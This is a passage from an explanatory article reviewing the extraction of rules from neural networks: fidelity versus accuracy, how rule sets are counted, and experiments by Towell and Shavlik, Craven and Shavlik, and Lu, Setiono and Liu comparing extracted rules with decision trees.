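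High fidelity, however, guarantees that the rules and the network have similar accuracy. Rules that agree with this network in 98% of cases must have an accuracy between 88% and 92%. At 100% fidelity the two accuracies are equal, as with the full rule lists in *NN2Rules*. Shortening those lists makes them easier to read but lowers their fidelity and accuracy.

With more than two classes, the rules and the network can both be wrong and still disagree. The upper limit stays the same, but the lower limit becomes a + r − 1, or zero if that is negative.

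### The cases that the network gets wrong

A single figure for fidelity mostly reflects the cases the network gets right. Rules that always gave the true class would have a fidelity of 90% to the network above without reproducing any of its mistakes, so they would not show where it fails. Researchers should therefore report fidelity separately for the cases the network gets right and wrong, as Towell and Shavlik did. Their rules matched the network much less often when it was wrong.

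When there are two classes, a reader can work out the separate figures from the usual three. The share of cases in which both the network and the rules are wrong is:

(1 + fidelity − a − r) / 2

Dividing this by 1 − a gives the fidelity on the network's mistakes. Applying the formula to Craven and Shavlik's results for TREPAN gives the last two columns of this table:

| Dataset | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Fidelity when the network is right | Fidelity when the network is wrong |
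|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 95% | 90% |
| Voting records | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 97% | 83% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 95% | 58% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 90% | 40% |

Craven and Shavlik describe all four sets of trees as close approximations to their networks. That seems fair for the heart disease trees, but the promoter trees reproduced only about 40% of the network's mistakes.

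Even when the rules and the network make the same mistakes, the cause may be mislabelled or unusual cases that would mislead almost any classifier. A useful check is to train a decision tree on the dataset's class labels, without using the network, and measure how often it agrees with the network. If it agrees as often as the extracted rules do, the rules reveal little about this particular network. *NN2Rules* includes a decision tree in its fidelity tests, and on most datasets the shortened rule lists agreed with the network more often than the tree did.

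Rules can also match the network's answers but reach them in a different way. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses the term "internal fidelity" for how well the rules reflect the way the original model reaches its answers, and calls it hard to assess. One approach is to rank the input features by their importance to the model and to the rules, then compare the rankings. In the Function 2 example, commission would rank high for a network that relied on it but not for rules based only on salary, even though the two might give identical answers on the available data.

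### Zhou's dilemma

Zhou and colleagues had developed an extraction method that could be set to produce rules with either high fidelity and moderate accuracy or high accuracy and moderate fidelity. In the 2004 paper, Zhou asks which setting is better.

When a network misclassifies a test case, the extracted rules cannot both match the network's answer and give the true class, so either their fidelity or their accuracy suffers. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. It matters in practice because several researchers had found that extracted rules classified new cases more accurately than the networks they came from. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would reduce their accuracy to that of the network.

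Zhou recommends choosing the measure according to the purpose. Someone who wants an accurate and readable classifier should ignore fidelity, because the network is only a tool for producing that classifier. When the purpose is to understand the network, Zhou recommends ignoring accuracy, and considers it undesirable for the rules to be more accurate than the network because they then do not show how it works. Zhou thought producing a classifier was the main purpose and criticised researchers for concentrating on fidelity.

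Accuracy and fidelity conflict only in the cases that the network gets wrong, so the word "dilemma" overstates the problem. In all other cases, a change that improves one measure improves the other. If a network is 90% accurate, rules that correct half of its mistakes and copy it everywhere else score 95% on both measures. Accuracy also has some use for someone who wants to understand a network, because it limits how high fidelity can be. If the rules' accuracy differs from the network's by 15 points, fidelity cannot be above 85%.

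In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, Bewley (2020) agrees with Zhou that there is no sensible compromise between the two purposes. Bewley finds the problem worse for programs that act in a changing environment, such as playing games or driving cars. In one experiment, researchers trained decision trees to copy several car-driving programs. The largest trees matched more than 99.9% of the decisions in an unseen test set, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

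High fidelity guarantees so little here partly because each decision affects the next situation. A copy that steers slightly differently will reach positions on the road that the original never encountered, and a test on the original's positions does not cover them. Bewley therefore distinguishes fidelity in the situations the original encounters, in those the copy encounters, and in those someone has chosen as important. The three values can differ for the same pair of programs.

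Researchers don't always choose a measure that suits their purpose. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* distinguishes between the two tasks, but notes that work on extracting rules from tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, compares methods by their predictions and neglects fidelity.

### Counting rules

Comprehensibility has no agreed formula, so researchers usually count rules or antecedents. The result depends on how they write the rules down. Towell and Shavlik discuss a concept that is true when exactly two of six conditions hold. Here are four ways to write it:

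| Form | Rules | Antecedents |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive rules, each with two plain and four negated antecedents | 15 | 90 |
| One rule: "at least 2 of the 6, and not at least 3 of the 6" | 1 | 12 |
| Ordered list: "if at least 3 of the 6, then no; if at least 2 of the 6, then yes; otherwise no" | 2, or 3 with the default | 12 |
| Intermediate rule: "if at least 3 of the 6, then Z; if at least 2 of the 6 and not Z, then yes" | 2 | 13 |

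The second form has one rule and two antecedents if each M-of-N condition counts as one antecedent, but 15 rules and 90 antecedents if it is first expanded into conjunctive rules. Either convention is valid, but a comparison between methods is meaningful only if it uses the same one for both.

The choice of size measure can reverse a ranking. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with two programs that learn decision trees directly from data: C4.5, whose tests each use one feature, and ID2-of-3, which uses M-of-N tests. On protein-coding DNA, ID2-of-3's trees averaged 66 tests and C4.5's averaged 155. Craven and Shavlik also counted the symbols in the tests, with N symbols for each M-of-N test. By that measure, ID2-of-3's trees were larger than C4.5's, with 455 symbols against 155. TREPAN's trees were the smallest on both measures, with 10 tests and 36 symbols.

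Rules with weighted antecedents are even harder to count. The earlier rule with weights of 5.1 and 3.5 has seven antecedents. Removing the weights turns it into three M-of-N rules with 14 antecedents, or 19 conjunctive rules with 51. Towell and Shavlik wrote that counting M-of-N rules "is not straightforward" and gave the figures from before removing the weights, which made their rule sets look smaller. Duch, Setiono and Żurada (2004), in *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding*, point out that a weighted M-of-N rule can be equivalent to a perceptron, a single network unit. Counting each weighted rule as one rule would mean that extraction achieves nothing, because a network with three hidden units and one output already consists of four such rules.

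Ordered lists and defaults also make a rule set look shorter. A default, for example, can stand for an entire class that no rule describes. Intermediate rules can make a rule set look longer. For Function 2, NeuroRule has twelve rules before substitution and four plus a default afterwards.

*An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) adds up the lengths of all the rules, which would give the 15 conjunctive rules above a score of 90. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists other common measures, including the number of different attributes, the length of the longest rule and how much the rules overlap.

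Alex Freitas has argued that a rule set with few rules is not necessarily comprehensible. According to *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, Freitas proposed a measure called "prediction-explanation size", which depends strongly on the average number of antecedents per rule. The measure suits a doctor who wants an explanation for one patient, since only the rules that apply to that patient matter. Total length is more relevant to someone who must read every rule before approving the whole system.

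### What readers find easier

All these measures are based on the assumption that smaller rule sets are easier to understand. In a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, people who worked with larger models gave fewer correct answers, took longer and felt less confident. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues investigated which kinds of complexity cause the difficulty. They wrote rule sets about which food and medicine suited imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact would change the recommendation.

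Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, because most of the others had failed the practice questions. People took about one second longer to answer correctly for each extra line in a rule set, and about six seconds longer for each newly defined concept. The effect of extra lines was statistically significant in only one of the two domains. Neither change significantly affected how often people were right, perhaps because they were told to put accuracy before speed. The rule sets had at most ten main lines, so we can infer little from these results about SUBSET's lists of 300 rules.

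Participants were about 8 to 13 seconds faster when a recurring combination of conditions was written out each time than when the rules defined it once and then used its name. This suggests that intermediate rules with invented terms, such as SUBSET's Z, slow readers down. The result may not apply to the intermediate conclusions in a KBANN network, whose names come from experts' own rules. Lage and colleagues mention an earlier study in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes helped them work faster.

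Rules seem to be harder to use when they are ordered. Lakkaraju and colleagues found in 2016 that people interpreted unordered rule sets faster and more accurately than ordered lists. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) sent a survey to 70 students and found that respondents were least accurate with the one method that produced an ordered list. The methods in that survey also differed in other ways, so order may not have been the only cause.

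However, people do not always prefer shorter rules. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule that covered about the same number of cases. Participants found the longer rules more plausible when they were about mushrooms or the quality of life in cities, but length made no clear difference for films or traffic accidents. Some participants may have misunderstood "and", and when the researchers added questions to check this, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. These judgments are about plausibility, which is different from whether people can use a rule correctly.

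Familiarity with the subject may explain some of the disagreement. The same paper describes a 2011 study in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand for labour data, a subject they were expected to know, but preferred smaller ones for contact lens data. In a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. They preferred a display that weighted every attribute for or against the diagnosis. That display is closer to NeuroLinear's points for heart disease than to a short list of rules.

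None of these experiments appears to have tested M-of-N rules. The case for the M-of-N method therefore still depends on a guess that people find "5 of 10" easier to use than a list of conjunctive rules.

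## Subset and M-of-N rules compared on DNA and MONK's problems

In 1993, Towell and Shavlik compared the subset and M-of-N methods by applying both to the same trained networks, for two DNA problems and two artificial puzzles called the MONK's problems. The M-of-N rules did better in almost every test. However, Towell and Shavlik had a stake in the result, since they had invented the M-of-N method and written SUBSET, the program they compared it with.

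### Two problems about DNA

In the promoter problem, a network has to decide whether a stretch of DNA contains a promoter. There are 106 examples, each 57 nucleotides long. Half contain a promoter. The other half come from a piece of viral DNA that probably contains none, because the protein that binds to promoters does not bind to it. The network has 228 inputs, four for each position, with one for each kind of nucleotide.

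The starting rules come from the biological literature. They require certain nucleotides in the two regions where the protein binds, about 10 and 35 nucleotides before the point where copying of the gene starts. They also require a suitable "conformation", meaning nucleotides that might twist the DNA so that the two regions line up. Every nucleotide in a pattern has to match, and none of the 53 promoters satisfies the rules. The rules therefore classify all 106 examples as non-promoters, which is correct for half of them.

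The other problem concerns splice junctions. When the cells of higher organisms make a protein, they cut some stretches out of the genetic sequence and keep the rest, and a splice junction is a boundary between the two. The network receives 60 nucleotides and classifies the middle as the start of a stretch to be cut, the end of one, or neither. Towell and Shavlik used a random 1,000 of the 3,190 examples to save computing time. Their 21 starting rules, taken from textbooks, classify 61% of the examples correctly, but mostly by labelling them "neither". The rules recognise 40% of one kind of boundary and 3% of the other.

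Three other programs competed with the extracted rules:

- C4.5 learns decision trees from the examples alone and turns them into rules.
- LINUS gives C4.5 extra inputs, which record whether each of the starting rules' conclusions is true for the example.
- EITHER edits the starting rules directly until they fit all the training examples.

EITHER cannot handle rules with negated conditions, so it has no results for splice junctions. For promoters, Towell and Shavlik took its results from the thesis of its developer, Ourston, rather than running it themselves.

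They tested the other programs with ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation, each using a different division of the examples. Tenfold cross-validation divides the examples into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. For promoters, each test set contained only 10 or 11 sequences. Repeating the procedure makes the results depend less on any one division, but it adds no new sequences. If the significance tests treated the repetitions as independent, they overstated how certain the results were.

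### Accuracy on new sequences

Towell and Shavlik showed the error rates as bars without numbers, both in 1993 and in their 1991 conference paper, but the approximate level is clear. Ortega, in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, puts the accuracy of comparable systems on promoters at around 93%. For splice junctions, Towell and colleagues plotted the errors of networks and rules on a scale that ends at 10%, so both were presumably more than 90% accurate.

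| Rules from | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| M-of-N | Close to the networks, and significantly better than all the other rules | Level with the networks, C4.5 and LINUS |
| SUBSET | About level with C4.5, LINUS and EITHER | Much worse than all the others |
| C4.5 and LINUS | Well behind M-of-N | Level with M-of-N |
| EITHER | Well behind M-of-N | Not tested |

Towell and Shavlik list as a major result that their rules are superior to those from methods that refine symbolic rules directly. That result comes only from the promoter problem, which has 106 examples. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules were no better than those of C4.5, which did not use the starting rules, and the comparison there did not include EITHER.

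The result against SUBSET is more secure because it holds on both problems. In the 1991 paper, Towell and Shavlik report it with 99.5% confidence for each. But besides producing a different form of rule, the M-of-N program retrains the network's biases after simplifying it, while SUBSET makes no adjustments after its search, which stopped at a fixed number of rules. Towell and Shavlik did not test SUBSET with retrained biases or M-of-N without retraining, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of grouping the weights from that of retraining.

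### Fidelity on the training examples

As noted earlier, Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples, not on new ones.

| Problem | Method | Overall agreement | When the network is right | When the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |

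The last row contains a mistake. It lists overall agreement as 99%, but that figure is an average of the two to its right, weighted by how often the network is right and wrong, so it has to lie between 10% and 98%. Rounding does not explain the difference.

The SUBSET figures for promoters give an idea of the correct value, because they describe the same networks. If p is the share of training examples that the networks got right, then

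0.90p + 0.24(1 − p) = 0.87

and p is about 0.95. With this value, the M-of-N rules would have agreed with the networks in about 94% of cases. Their lead over SUBSET would then be about 7 points instead of 12, the same as on splice junctions. This assumes that the overall figure is the wrong one and that the others are correct.

Both methods reproduced few of the networks' mistakes, and M-of-N reproduced fewer than SUBSET. The promoter problem has only two answers, so rules that disagree with a network's wrong answer must be right. The M-of-N rules therefore corrected about nine in ten of the networks' mistakes on the training examples, which makes them a poor guide to where the networks fail. However, these figures rest on few cases, because a network that is right about 95% of the time makes only four or five mistakes on its roughly 95 promoter training examples, and the training sets share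 many examples.

### The size of the rule sets

SUBSET extracted an average of 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents for splice junctions. Both sets were too large for Towell and Shavlik's chart. The M-of-N sets had fewer rules than the starting sets and about as many antecedents. The M-of-N rules were counted before their weights were removed, which favours M-of-N. Correcting for this would hardly close the gap, because the program never replaces one rule with more than five.

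The methods rank differently by antecedents per rule, with C4.5, LINUS and EITHER having the fewest. M-of-N's rules were slightly longer than SUBSET's and contained more negated antecedents, which earlier psychological research had found harder to understand.

Towell and Shavlik also printed a set of promoter rules that each method extracted from the same network, which was trained on all 106 examples. The M-of-N set has nine rules. For SUBSET, they lowered the limits on the search to get a list short enough to print, and the resulting 36 rules were wrong about a quarter of the time.

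| Conclusion | M-of-N rules | Shortened SUBSET rules |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter | Both binding regions are present | Both binding regions are present |
| Region near −35 | Four alternatives, such as "at least 3 of the 5 nucleotides in C–TGAC" | Any two of three intermediate conclusions, each with five alternative patterns; or any of five further patterns |
| Region near −10 | Four alternatives, three of which are weighted sums | Twelve alternative patterns, such as an A and two Ts in set places |

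(The dash in C–TGAC stands for any nucleotide.)

The M-of-N rules make it easier to see what training changed. One starting rule required all six nucleotides of CTTGAC, while the corresponding extracted rule requires any three of five. Another starting rule, which required all of TTG–CA, did not change during training.

SUBSET's patterns contain similar ideas, but the reader has to find them. One of its intermediate conclusions has five patterns, each with a C in a fixed place and two of the four nucleotides before it (T, T, G and A). There are six ways to choose two from four, so the group almost means "C, and 2 of the other 4". The sixth pattern may be missing because its two nucleotides have slightly smaller weights, or because SUBSET had reached its limit. The limit seems more likely, since every group of patterns for this region has exactly five.

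M-of-N rules can also obscure a simple idea. One rule for the region near −10 has two parts:

- At least two of these are true: there is a C in one place, an A in the next, and a T in a third place further on.
- None of these is true: there is an A or G instead of the C, any other nucleotide instead of the A, or a C or G instead of the T.

The A is compulsory because the second part of the rule excludes every alternative to it, even though any two of the three nucleotides appear to be enough. The rule accepts exactly three combinations: C, A and T; C, A and A; and T, A and T. Three conjunctive rules would be easier to read here.

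Five of the nine rules keep their numerical weights, so Baffes and Mooney (1993) remark in *Symbolic Revision of Theories with M-of-N Rules* that they are not strictly M-of-N rules.

Neither printed rule set includes conformation, although the starting rules required it. EITHER also dropped it, and LINUS seldom used it. A biologist whom Ourston consulted also supported leaving it out. Towell and Shavlik conclude that conformation matters less than biologists had suggested, and that learning programs can provide evidence about biological theories. The agreement between programs makes it unlikely that the M-of-N method alone caused this result. But all of them learned from the same small collection of promoters, so their agreement is weak evidence about promoters that differ from these.

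Towell and colleagues added spare units to the splice-junction network and checked whether the rules for those units stayed the same across the ten training sessions of a cross-validation. In a typical set of rules, about two thirds of the antecedents also appeared in at least six of the other nine sessions. That is fairly consistent, though any two of the training sets shared 89% of their examples.

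### The MONK's problems

Nobody knows the correct rules for real DNA, so nobody can tell how far the starting rules are from them. Towell and Shavlik therefore used the MONK's problems, which Sebastian Thrun and colleagues devised in 1991 to compare 25 learning programs. The problems concern imaginary figures with six features: head shape, body shape, jacket colour, whether they are smiling, what they are holding, and whether they wear a tie. There are 432 possible figures, few enough to test every one.

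In the "same shape" problem, a figure is a monk if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. Nine of the 23 programs tested on this problem in 1991 classified every figure correctly, and the average score was 88.8%. In the "exactly two" problem, a figure is a monk if exactly two of six conditions hold, such as a round head or a red jacket. Only four of 25 programs classified every figure correctly. The average was 76.3%, not much better than the 67.1% a program would score by always answering "no", which is correct for 290 of the 432 figures.

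Towell and Shavlik started with the correct rules and damaged them in various ways. They deleted antecedents, added unnecessary ones, or swapped correct antecedents for unnecessary ones. For the "same shape" problem they also negated some antecedents, and for the "exactly two" problem they changed the number, for example to "exactly four" or "three or more". This gave five damaged versions of the first set of rules and 15 of the second. The test for each version went as follows:

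1. Build a network from the damaged rules and train it on a small share of the figures until it classifies all of these correctly.
2. Extract rules from it with both methods.
3. Test the network and both sets of rules on all 432 figures.
4. If any of the three makes a mistake, start again with a fresh copy of the network and a slightly larger training set that includes the previous one.

Towell and Shavlik reported the size of the smallest training set from which the network, the M-of-N rules and the SUBSET rules each became perfect, averaged over 25 repetitions.

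In seven of the 15 versions of the "exactly two" problem, the network could not learn its training examples, and Towell and Shavlik left these versions out of their charts. (The kinds of damage they list as causing failure seem to add up to at least eight versions.) Swapping a single antecedent was enough to cause this failure. An ordinary network with random starting weights learned the same problem reliably from 47% of the figures, so starting with these damaged rules was worse than starting with none. Training had apparently led the networks to a poor solution that small changes in the weights could not improve. When this happened, neither method extracted the right rules often.

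*A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) reports that Towell found in separate experiments that a network built from rules outperformed an ordinary one until unnecessary antecedents had expanded the rules by 50%. Deleting more than 25% of the antecedents also removed the advantage.

On 12 of the 13 versions that the networks could learn, the M-of-N rules became perfect with fewer examples than the network needed. They usually matched the original, undamaged rules exactly, but for one version of the "same shape" problem they included several useless antecedents. SUBSET mostly needed more examples than either the network or M-of-N, though it needed fewer than the network on several versions and fewer than M-of-N on one. It never succeeded on one version of the "same shape" problem, although the network learned that version reliably from half of the figures.

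The correct answer to the "same shape" problem consists of four short conjunctive rules, which ought to suit SUBSET. M-of-N's success there shows that it does not depend entirely on problems with an M-of-N structure.

But the test measures whether the rules are correct, not whether they describe the network. If the network still misclassifies a few figures, rules that reproduce it exactly will fail the test, while rules that ignore its small errors will pass. So part of M-of-N's advantage over SUBSET may come from departing from the network where the network is wrong. The test also starts from a damaged version of the right answer and uses problems without mislabelled examples, where leaving out small weights is unlikely to hurt.

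### Does extraction cure overfitting?

Towell (1991), in *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks*, reported with some surprise that extracted rules were often more accurate on new examples than the networks they came from. Towell and Shavlik attributed this to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training examples as well as the real pattern. The effects of accidental features tend to be spread across many small weights. The M-of-N program removes most of these weights, so the rules lose some accuracy on the training examples but may gain some on new ones.

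The best evidence comes from a change in training. In early tests, the rules were significantly more accurate than the networks on both DNA problems. Towell and Shavlik then changed the training to reduce overfitting. For the 1991 paper, for example, they set aside one tenth of the examples to decide when to stop training. The networks improved, the rules stayed about the same, and the difference was no longer significant on either problem. This supports the explanation, but it also means that the rules had outperformed networks that could have been trained better.

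The MONK's results are also consistent with this. Whenever the M-of-N rules were perfect and the network was not, the network had classified all its training examples correctly but misclassified other examples because of small weights.

Towell and Shavlik also point out that accuracy differed less between training and test examples for the rules than for the networks. This is weaker evidence, because SUBSET's rules had the same property but were poor on both. Taken literally, the fidelity figures for promoters even suggest the opposite. They imply that the M-of-N rules classified about 98% of the training examples correctly and the networks about 95%, so the rules lost no accuracy there. At least one of those figures is wrong, however, so this may not mean much.

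If the explanation is right, the improvement comes mostly from simplifying the network, not from expressing it as rules. The simplified network should be as accurate as the rules, which only restate it, and other ways of pruning a network might work equally well. Towell and Shavlik call rule extraction an extreme form of pruning, and note that researchers who pruned networks without extracting rules had also seen better results on new examples.

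### How well the promoter problem suits M-of-N rules

Towell and Shavlik offer two possible reasons why M-of-N rules beat C4.5, LINUS and EITHER on promoters. The first is that a network can adjust rules in very small steps, while a program like EITHER has to add or delete whole antecedents. The second is that the problem may suit M-of-N rules, which the other programs could not easily express. Overfitting does not explain the difference.

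The biology makes the second reason plausible. The protein attaches to the DNA through several chemical bonds, and may need only most of them to form. Towell and Shavlik mention three nucleotides in the region near −10 that each occur in about 85% of promoters. If they vary independently, all three are present in only 0.85³, or 61%, of promoters, but at least two are present in 94%. A rule that requires all three will miss many promoters that a "2 of 3" rule would find.

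Ortega tested this idea without a neural network by deleting the conformation requirement and allowing every pattern in the remaining starting rules to miss a fixed number of nucleotides.

| Misses allowed per pattern | Promoters missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 0 | 53.8% |
| 1 | 28 | 0 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 93.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 16 | 84.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 44 | 58.5% |

With two misses allowed, the old rules are about as accurate as the systems that learn from examples. When each pattern has its own number of allowed misses, the best of the 388,800 possible combinations is 97.2% accurate. These scores slightly overstate the rules' accuracy because Ortega chose the number of misses using all 106 examples. But a program that chose a single number from 85 examples still averaged 92.5% on the other 21. So with the right form of rule, adjusting one number is enough to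 achieve most of the accuracy possible on this dataset.

Baffes and Mooney came to a similar conclusion by improving EITHER. Their new version, NEITHER, can change how many antecedents a rule requires, up or down, so that "all 6" becomes "5 of 6". On promoters it was significantly more accurate than EITHER and about as accurate as KBANN. It trained on 90 examples in under nine seconds, while backpropagation took almost 300 seconds. The revised rules were also slightly shorter than the starting rules. The comparison with KBANN is indirect, since Baffes and Mooney took KBANN's results from Towell's thesis, which used different subsets of the data. Even so, a program without a neural network seems to have matched KBANN's accuracy once it could use M-of-N rules. That makes the form of the rules a better explanation for M-of-N's success on promoters than the small steps of neural training.

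Towell and Shavlik had allowed for this possibility. They also expected subset algorithms to do as well as M-of-N on problems whose solutions are sets of conjunctive rules. In 1992 Shavlik also conceded that the results might be specific to the problems, but he still thought that adjusting a network's weights was generally a better way to refine rules for real problems than searching through the rules themselves. The two approaches do equally well on the promoter data, so those data don't show which is better.

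The Wisconsin group soon moved on to methods that do not need a network built from rules. An abstract from the University of Wisconsin Machine Learning Research Group describes a 1994 program that learns either conjunctive or M-of-N rules by querying the network, and reports that it was more efficient than methods that search for rules. In *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* (2021), Raymond Mooney, who worked on EITHER and NEITHER, and Jude Shavlik write that research on refining rules never had the lasting impact of some other work of that time, though they see a close connection between rule extraction and the current interest in explaining deep networks.

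## X2R and NeuroRule compared with decision trees and other rule generators

Lu, Setiono and Liu wanted to convince database researchers that neural networks were worth using, so they compared NeuroRule with C4.5 rather than with other extraction methods. Towell and Shavlik had applied their two methods to the same trained networks, but when NeuroRule and C4.5 produce different rules, the cause may be the network, the extraction method or the form in which each program received the data.

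### NeuroRule and C4.5 on eight artificial problems

Lu and colleagues used the ten functions from Agrawal's group, which include Functions 2 and 4, and generated 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases for each. They dropped Functions 8 and 10 because the classes were too unequal in size for a meaningful test, though they still refer in their conclusion to high-quality rules from all ten datasets.

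| Function | Network, training | C4.5, training | Network, test | C4.5, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 90.6% | 94.0% | 92.9% | 89.7% |
| 5 | 90.4% | 96.8% | 93.1% | 94.4% |
| 6 | 90.1% | 94.0% | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| 7 | 91.9% | 98.1% | 91.4% | 93.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 94.4% | 90.9% | 91.8% |

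On the test cases, the networks did better on three functions and C4.5 on four, with a tie on Function 1. The networks averaged 94.9% and C4.5 averaged 94.5%. On Functions 6 and 9, C4.5 led by fewer than ten cases in 1,000, which could easily be due to chance.

Lu and colleagues write in their introduction that the extracted rules usually have a lower error rate than rules from decision-tree methods. The table does not support this, and its network columns describe the pruned networks, not the rules. In their other 1995 paper, Setiono and Liu claimed only that the two kinds of rules were comparable in accuracy, number and length.

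C4.5 fitted the training cases at least as well as the networks on every function, but Lu and colleagues had slightly disturbed those cases, and C4.5 probably learned some of the disturbances as if they were real. The test data were apparently left undisturbed, since three networks scored 100% on them. The network for Function 2 classified every test case correctly but only 96.3% of the training cases, whereas C4.5 classified 98.7% of those training cases correctly.

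The networks were also at a disadvantage because, as Lu and colleagues mention, pruning had made them less accurate. The researchers kept removing links as long as training accuracy stayed above 90%, and for Functions 4, 5, 6 and 9 it ended up below 91%. Three of C4.5's four wins were on these functions. The short rule lists and the accuracy figures both depend on the 90% limit.

### Boundaries supplied in advance

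For Function 2, NeuroRule produced four rules and a default. C4.5rules, the part of C4.5 that turns a tree into rules, produced 18 and a default. Ten of the 18 describe group B, which is also the default class in both lists, so it is fairer to compare NeuroRule's four rules for group A with C4.5rules' eight.

NeuroRule's salary inputs were thresholds at multiples of 25,000, which include every salary boundary in Function 2. C4.5's printed rules show that it had to find its own boundaries in the noisy data.

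| True salary boundary | Closest boundary in C4.5's five main rules |
|---|---|
| 25,000 | 26,812 |
| 50,000 | 51,638 |
| 100,000 | 98,469 |
| 125,000 | 121,461 |

(Both programs replaced the boundary at 75,000 with a condition on commission.)

These five rules describe nearly all of Function 2, though their boundaries are slightly wrong. The other three seem to come from noise. One assigns everyone aged 51 or under who earns between 125,706 and 127,088 to group A, although all these people belong to group B. The other two include conditions on house value and loan size, which Function 2 does not use.

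Because Lu and colleagues published both the rules and the distributions the data were drawn from, we can estimate where C4.5's errors came from. Its eight rules for group A should misclassify about 4% of people, which agrees with its test accuracy of 96.0%. The five main rules alone should misclassify about 3.5%, all of them close to a salary or age boundary. So C4.5 found the right structure, and it was less accurate than NeuroRule mainly because it did not place the boundaries exactly.

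A fairer test, which Lu and colleagues do not report, would have given C4.5 the same 86 true-or-false inputs as the network. With these inputs, C4.5 could have placed its boundaries exactly and might have needed hardly any more rules than NeuroRule.

On Function 4, NeuroRule produced five rules for group A. C4.5rules produced 20 rules, ten of them for group A, and one of these ten depends on the make of the person's car, which is irrelevant. NeuroRule's rules miss people under 40 with little education who earn 25,000 to 50,000, and people aged 40 to 59 with the lowest or highest level of education who earn 100,000 to 125,000. Each of these two sets of people makes up about 2.5% of the population.

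The rules also wrongly include about 3% of people, so their accuracy should be about 92%. That is close to the pruned network's 92.9%, which supports the claim that extraction preserved the network's accuracy. It is also higher than C4.5's 89.7%, so NeuroRule's advantage on Function 4 seems real, but the salary boundaries are again multiples of 25,000.

Lu and colleagues also tested the five rules on larger samples. One rule misclassified about 17% of the 46 people it covered in the sample of 1,000, but about 22% of the 503 it covered in a sample of 10,000. The error rate measured for a single rule can be imprecise even with 1,000 test cases, because each rule covers only a few of them.

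Lu and colleagues printed no rules for Functions 5, 6, 7 and 9, the four on which C4.5 was more accurate. For Functions 1 to 3, they say that NeuroRule recovered the original function. The evidence that NeuroRule's rules are shorter than C4.5's therefore comes mostly from problems on which its networks were also at least as accurate. They acknowledge that NeuroRule takes longer to run than C4.5 but give no times.

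### NeuroLinear on real data

NeuroLinear, which uses X2R to generate its rules, had a better test. Setiono and Liu ran ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation on each of five real datasets of 208 to 699 cases, producing 100 networks per dataset. NeuroLinear takes numeric attributes directly, so nobody supplied it with boundaries.

| Dataset | Pruned networks | NeuroLinear | C4.5rules | Rules, NeuroLinear | Rules, C4.5rules |
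|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 83.8% | 83.6% | 84.2% | 6.6 | 14.6 |
| Boston housing | 81.5% | 80.6% | 83.8% | 3.1 | 15.2 |
| Heart disease | 78.9% | 78.2% | 75.5% | 5.7 | 12.9 |
| Breast cancer | 94.6% | 95.7% | 95.3% | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| Sonar | 88.6% | 85.4% | 85.6% | 7.0 | 9.7 |

NeuroLinear produced fewer rules than C4.5rules on every dataset, and Setiono and Liu found these differences highly significant. They found no significant difference in accuracy, but the programs may still have differed, because C4.5rules was cross-validated only once, which gave ten results per dataset against NeuroLinear's 100. C4.5rules was 3.2 points more accurate on Boston housing, but with so few results, only a lead of nearly six points would have been significant.

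NeuroLinear produces fewer rules because its conditions can test weighted sums of many attributes. The sonar data have 60 numeric attributes, so a single condition could contain 60 terms. Setiono and Liu report the number of rules but not their length, so these results don't show which rule sets are shorter overall.

Duch and colleagues compare adding different attributes together to "mixing apples with oranges", but they think the ability to follow sloping boundaries may matter more for accuracy than the soft boundaries of fuzzy rules.

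In the heart-disease example from the X2R section, Setiono and Liu illustrated their method with a network that gave two rules and a default. The average for that dataset was 5.7 rules, with a standard deviation of more than four, so some networks must have given far longer lists.

Setiono and Liu call the fidelity of the rules "high" but give no figure. The difference in accuracy between the rules and the networks on sonar means that average fidelity on that dataset was at most 96.8%, and it could have been much lower.

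NeuroLinear can also be roughly compared with TREPAN on heart disease, because Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on data from the same Cleveland patients. TREPAN's trees were 81.8% accurate and NeuroLinear's rules 78.2%, but TREPAN started from better networks, which were 84.5% accurate against 78.9% for NeuroLinear's. TREPAN lost more accuracy during extraction. When rules come from different networks, a difference in their accuracy can reflect the networks more than the extraction methods.

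### REx and X2R on seasons and golf

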